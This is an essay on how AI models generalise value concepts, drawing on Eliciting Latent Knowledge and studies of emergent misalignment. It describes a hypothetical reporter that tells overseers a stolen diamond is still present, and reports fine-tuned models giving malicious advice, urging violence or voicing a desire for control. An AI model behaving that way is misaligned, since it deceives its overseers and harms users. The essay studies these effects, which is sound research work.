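Even if the raters make no mistakes in training, the model may learn the wrong property. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally even though the video looks normal. To get at this information, we train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", with people's answers as labels.

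One possible reporter is a direct translator, which finds the part of the system's activations that tracks the diamond and reports its contents. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say. Both answer every training question correctly if people judged those cases correctly. When the thief uses the picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

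The human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator. A direct translator has to connect the system's concepts with ours, which may take more bits as the two sets of concepts become less alike. A simulator needs a model of human judgement, which need not become longer as the system's other concepts become stranger. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising reporters for complexity or computation, but described cases in which each penalty would still fail. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument doesn't show that training usually produces a simulator.

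A language model may already represent human judgement well, because it was trained on a great deal of text in which people give their opinions. Suppose it has a feature for "people would call this harmful". Specifying one feature in a dictionary of 131,072 takes 17 bits. If representing whether something is really harmful requires combining ten other features, specifying those takes up to 170 bits, plus the bits for their weights. The comparison would reverse if the model had a single feature for harm and people's opinions about harm had to be constructed from several others. Which property takes fewer bits to specify therefore depends on the features the model already has.

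One could try to avoid the raters by using a test that truth must pass. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to train a probe, without any labels, to give consistent answers to such pairs. If the probe assigns probability p₊ to "this advice is harmful" and p₋ to "this advice is not harmful", its loss is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe for giving both statements a probability of one half.

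*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al. 2023) proves that this test cannot single out truth. Suppose h is 1 when a question has a given property and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, whatever the property is. It could be harm, the raters' opinion or being about something that happened on a Tuesday. In experiments, the researchers added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each text, and the probe often learned which word was there instead of what the text said. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn her opinion.

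### From insecure code to other bad advice

So far the model's preference for one evaluative property over another has been hypothetical, but there is experimental evidence about a related choice, between doing something bad in one narrow area and doing bad things in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

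Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests in one area at a time, then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice on the same subjects did not.

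In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues obtained similar results with four smaller models whose weights are public. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of either good or subtly harmful advice, then collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

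| Model | After good advice (highest of three areas) | After harmful medical advice | After harmful legal advice | After harmful security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

With 240 answers per model, 0.4 per cent is a single answer. A language model rated which answers were misaligned, so the figures are closer to "rated harmful" than to "harmful".

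The result bears on simplicity because the training examples, which are all medical questions, fit two policies. The broad policy is to give bad answers to every question, and the narrow one is to give bad answers to medical questions and good answers to all others. The narrow policy resembles grue, with the subject of the question in place of the date. The models moved towards the broad policy, although one might expect the narrow one to be easier to learn because it is closer to how they behaved at the start, with no change outside medicine.

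### Why the broad solution may be cheaper

A very small change to a model can produce the effect. In Wang and colleagues' summary, Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in a model with 14 billion parameters they reached 40 per cent misaligned answers with 99 per cent coherence. Turner and colleagues could also produce it by adding a rank-1 adapter to a single weight matrix. If the matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the adapter changes the output to

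Wx + b(a · x)

Here a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The adapter always pushes the output along the direction b, and a · x determines how far. For the broad policy, b can be a direction that makes answers worse, and a · x has to be large for most inputs. For the narrow policy, a · x has to be large for medical questions and close to zero for all others, so a must also encode the difference between them. The training examples don't reward the model for learning that difference.

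Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a misalignment direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. As Wang and colleagues describe it, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned, which suggests that models trained in different areas had learned a similar direction.

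In later work, Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when we disturb the parameters.

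We can express both measures as description lengths. Suppose we encode a change to the parameters with a code that gives shorter descriptions to smaller changes, based on a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A change Δ then costs

‖Δ‖²/(2σ² ln 2)

bits more than no change at all, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. If σ is 1, a broad solution of length 10 costs 72 bits and a narrow one of length 15 costs 162. Stability saves bits because we can specify the parameters less precisely. For example, if 50 parameters can each tolerate twice as large an error, we save 50 bits. These numbers are invented, and the length of a change depends on the coordinates we use for the parameters, but they show how the broad policy could be simpler for a network as well as in words.

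The narrow solution was also hard to reach in other experiments. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, which might have led to different solutions. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. Misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each answer instead of showing the model what to write. A score contains far less information than a written answer, but rewarding incorrect answers still caused broad misalignment. They conclude that misalignment in general is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

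### One property or several

We need to know whether this broad property is a single property before we ask whether it is natural. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous instructions. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out items from the area they had trained each model on. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in what they did wrong. A single rate can't show these differences. For example, if a model's rate of deception rises by 40 percentage points and nothing else changes, its average increase over the eight kinds is 5 points, the same as if every kind had risen by 5.

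Wang and colleagues also found differences inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one, which they call the toxic persona, made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

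These results don't rule out a common property. Each model might have learned to be bad in general and also picked up something from its own training examples, just as two cruel people may be cruel in different ways. But the broad property could equally be a loose family of traits that tend to occur together. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between their models.

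The effect can also depend on features of the data that have nothing to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. When the researchers made the lengths comparable without changing the content, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The researchers found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. This weakens the case for a single simple property, since what a detector attributes to badness might partly be an effect of length.

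### A natural property or a familiar kind of character

If the models did learn something fairly unified, there are two ways to read the result. On one reading, bad advice about medicine, law and code is similar because it all harms people, and the models generalise across it because being harmful is a natural property. On the other, the models learned from human writing which kinds of conduct go together, and fine-tuning drew on that grouping.

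The features that control misalignment give some support to the second reading. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the other nine activate on sarcasm or fiction. After reinforcement learning on incorrect answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. The researchers suggest that models learn many kinds of characters from their training text. A character who gives terrible medical advice in a story is also likely to lie, threaten people and want power, so a model that learns to write like that character will do all of them.

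If this is right, the property that was simple for the model to represent is closer to "what a bad character would say" than to "harmful". A villain's callousness shows in everything he says, but a kind farmer who sincerely believes his hens feel nothing can cause them needless suffering without being callous. In a model that sorts conduct by character, simplicity would therefore favour callousness as the meaning of "cruel", even if causing needless suffering were the more natural property.

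Vetter and colleagues tested the link with text more directly. They first looked for features that caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 produced 62 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 35 per cent from fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 such features. Many described villains, domination or manipulation, while others covered all sorts of subjects in a mocking or sarcastic tone. The models' training data is not public, so these documents only indicate what kind of text may have shaped the features.

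Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably reproduce the effect. When the researchers turned human-written documents into answers to matching prompts, at most 4.6 per cent of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, and in that case 32 per cent were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misaligned share rose to 10.4 per cent, with less than 10 per cent incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent misaligned answers. The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the format or the wording. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model has already learned to its role as an assistant, rather than teach it a new one.

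Zhang and colleagues got a different result with human writing. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, using either the answer with the most votes or the one with the fewest. Both made the models broadly misaligned, although the unpopular answers had a larger effect. Since popular answers also caused misalignment, some of the effect may come from the model losing its earlier safety training rather than learning to be bad. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. In their tests on human data, the safety-trained GPT-4o stayed below 1 per cent misaligned unless it also became noticeably incoherent. The version without safety training could become more misaligned while staying coherent, but mostly in the few areas where it had been slightly misaligned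 from the start.

The evidence fits the text-based reading somewhat better, since many of the features that matter respond to fiction and tone. But the two readings are compatible, since people may write about villains as they do because harmful acts really are alike. As with agreement between models that share data, the experiments can't show how much the text reflects the acts themselves and how much it reflects our ways of describing them.

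### Cases that the data leave out

Neither reading would settle how a value word applies to cases unlike any in the data. Harm could be pain, the frustration of someone's desires or the loss of something valuable, and these nearly always occur together in ordinary bad advice. They don't all occur together when someone painlessly kills a hen or betrays a friend who never finds out. Even if we knew the models had learned a natural property, we wouldn't know which of the three it was.

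If the models absorbed a human grouping, it covers only the cases that human practice covers. People may not have written about a new case, or they may disagree about it. The model will still score the case, because a direction in activation space assigns a number to every input. Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how misaligned a model's answers to a question would be from how it had represented that question before fine-tuning. A model may thus classify a new case as harmful because it represents the case much like familiar harmful ones, perhaps for reasons unrelated to harm.

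To compare the two readings, we would have to change how the training text groups conduct while keeping the effects of that conduct the same. Vetter and colleagues say adding or removing documents during the original training would be the direct test of their account, but that it was beyond their budget. Researchers could do this by training small models on stories about an invented town.

Suppose in these stories, people who give bad medical advice usually wear green cloaks but are no more likely than anyone else to sabotage bridges. The stories also include patients falling ill and people dying when bridges collapse. We train a model on the stories, fine-tune it on bad medical advice, then ask it about clothing and bridges.

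| What the model generalises by | Recommends green cloaks more often? | Recommends sabotaging bridges more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of conduct go together in the text | Yes | No |
| Harm | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

We would also need a comparison model trained on stories in which the same people give bad advice and sabotage bridges, to check that a model of this size can generalise from one to the other. If the first model still recommended sabotage, we could not explain that by an association between bad advice and sabotage in its stories. The result would favour the view that harm was simple for the model in its own right, although the stories' writers would still have chosen which effects to mention.

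We could use the same town to separate "harmful" from "rated harmful". The stories could include inspectors who rate harmful things correctly, except that they never notice slow poisons. We would fine-tune one copy of the model to recommend things that are both harmful and rated harmful, which excludes slow poisons, and then ask it about slow poisons. If it recommended them as readily as fast ones, it would have generalised by harm. If it recommended only fast ones, it would probably have generalised by the inspectors' ratings.

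A further version would test whether one property is easier to learn by a wide enough margin to outweigh differences in use, as Dunaway and McPherson need. Two sets of stories would describe the same events, but the people in one would call acts "wrong" mainly for their consequences and those in the other mainly for breaking duties. We would train models on each set and test how they apply "wrong" to acts that neither set mentions. If both groups of models gave the same verdicts, even where the two communities' habits would lead to different ones, that would be some evidence that one property is that much easier to learn. If each group's verdicts matched the habits of the community in its stories, learned simplicity would give us no reason to think that the two communities' words share a meaning.
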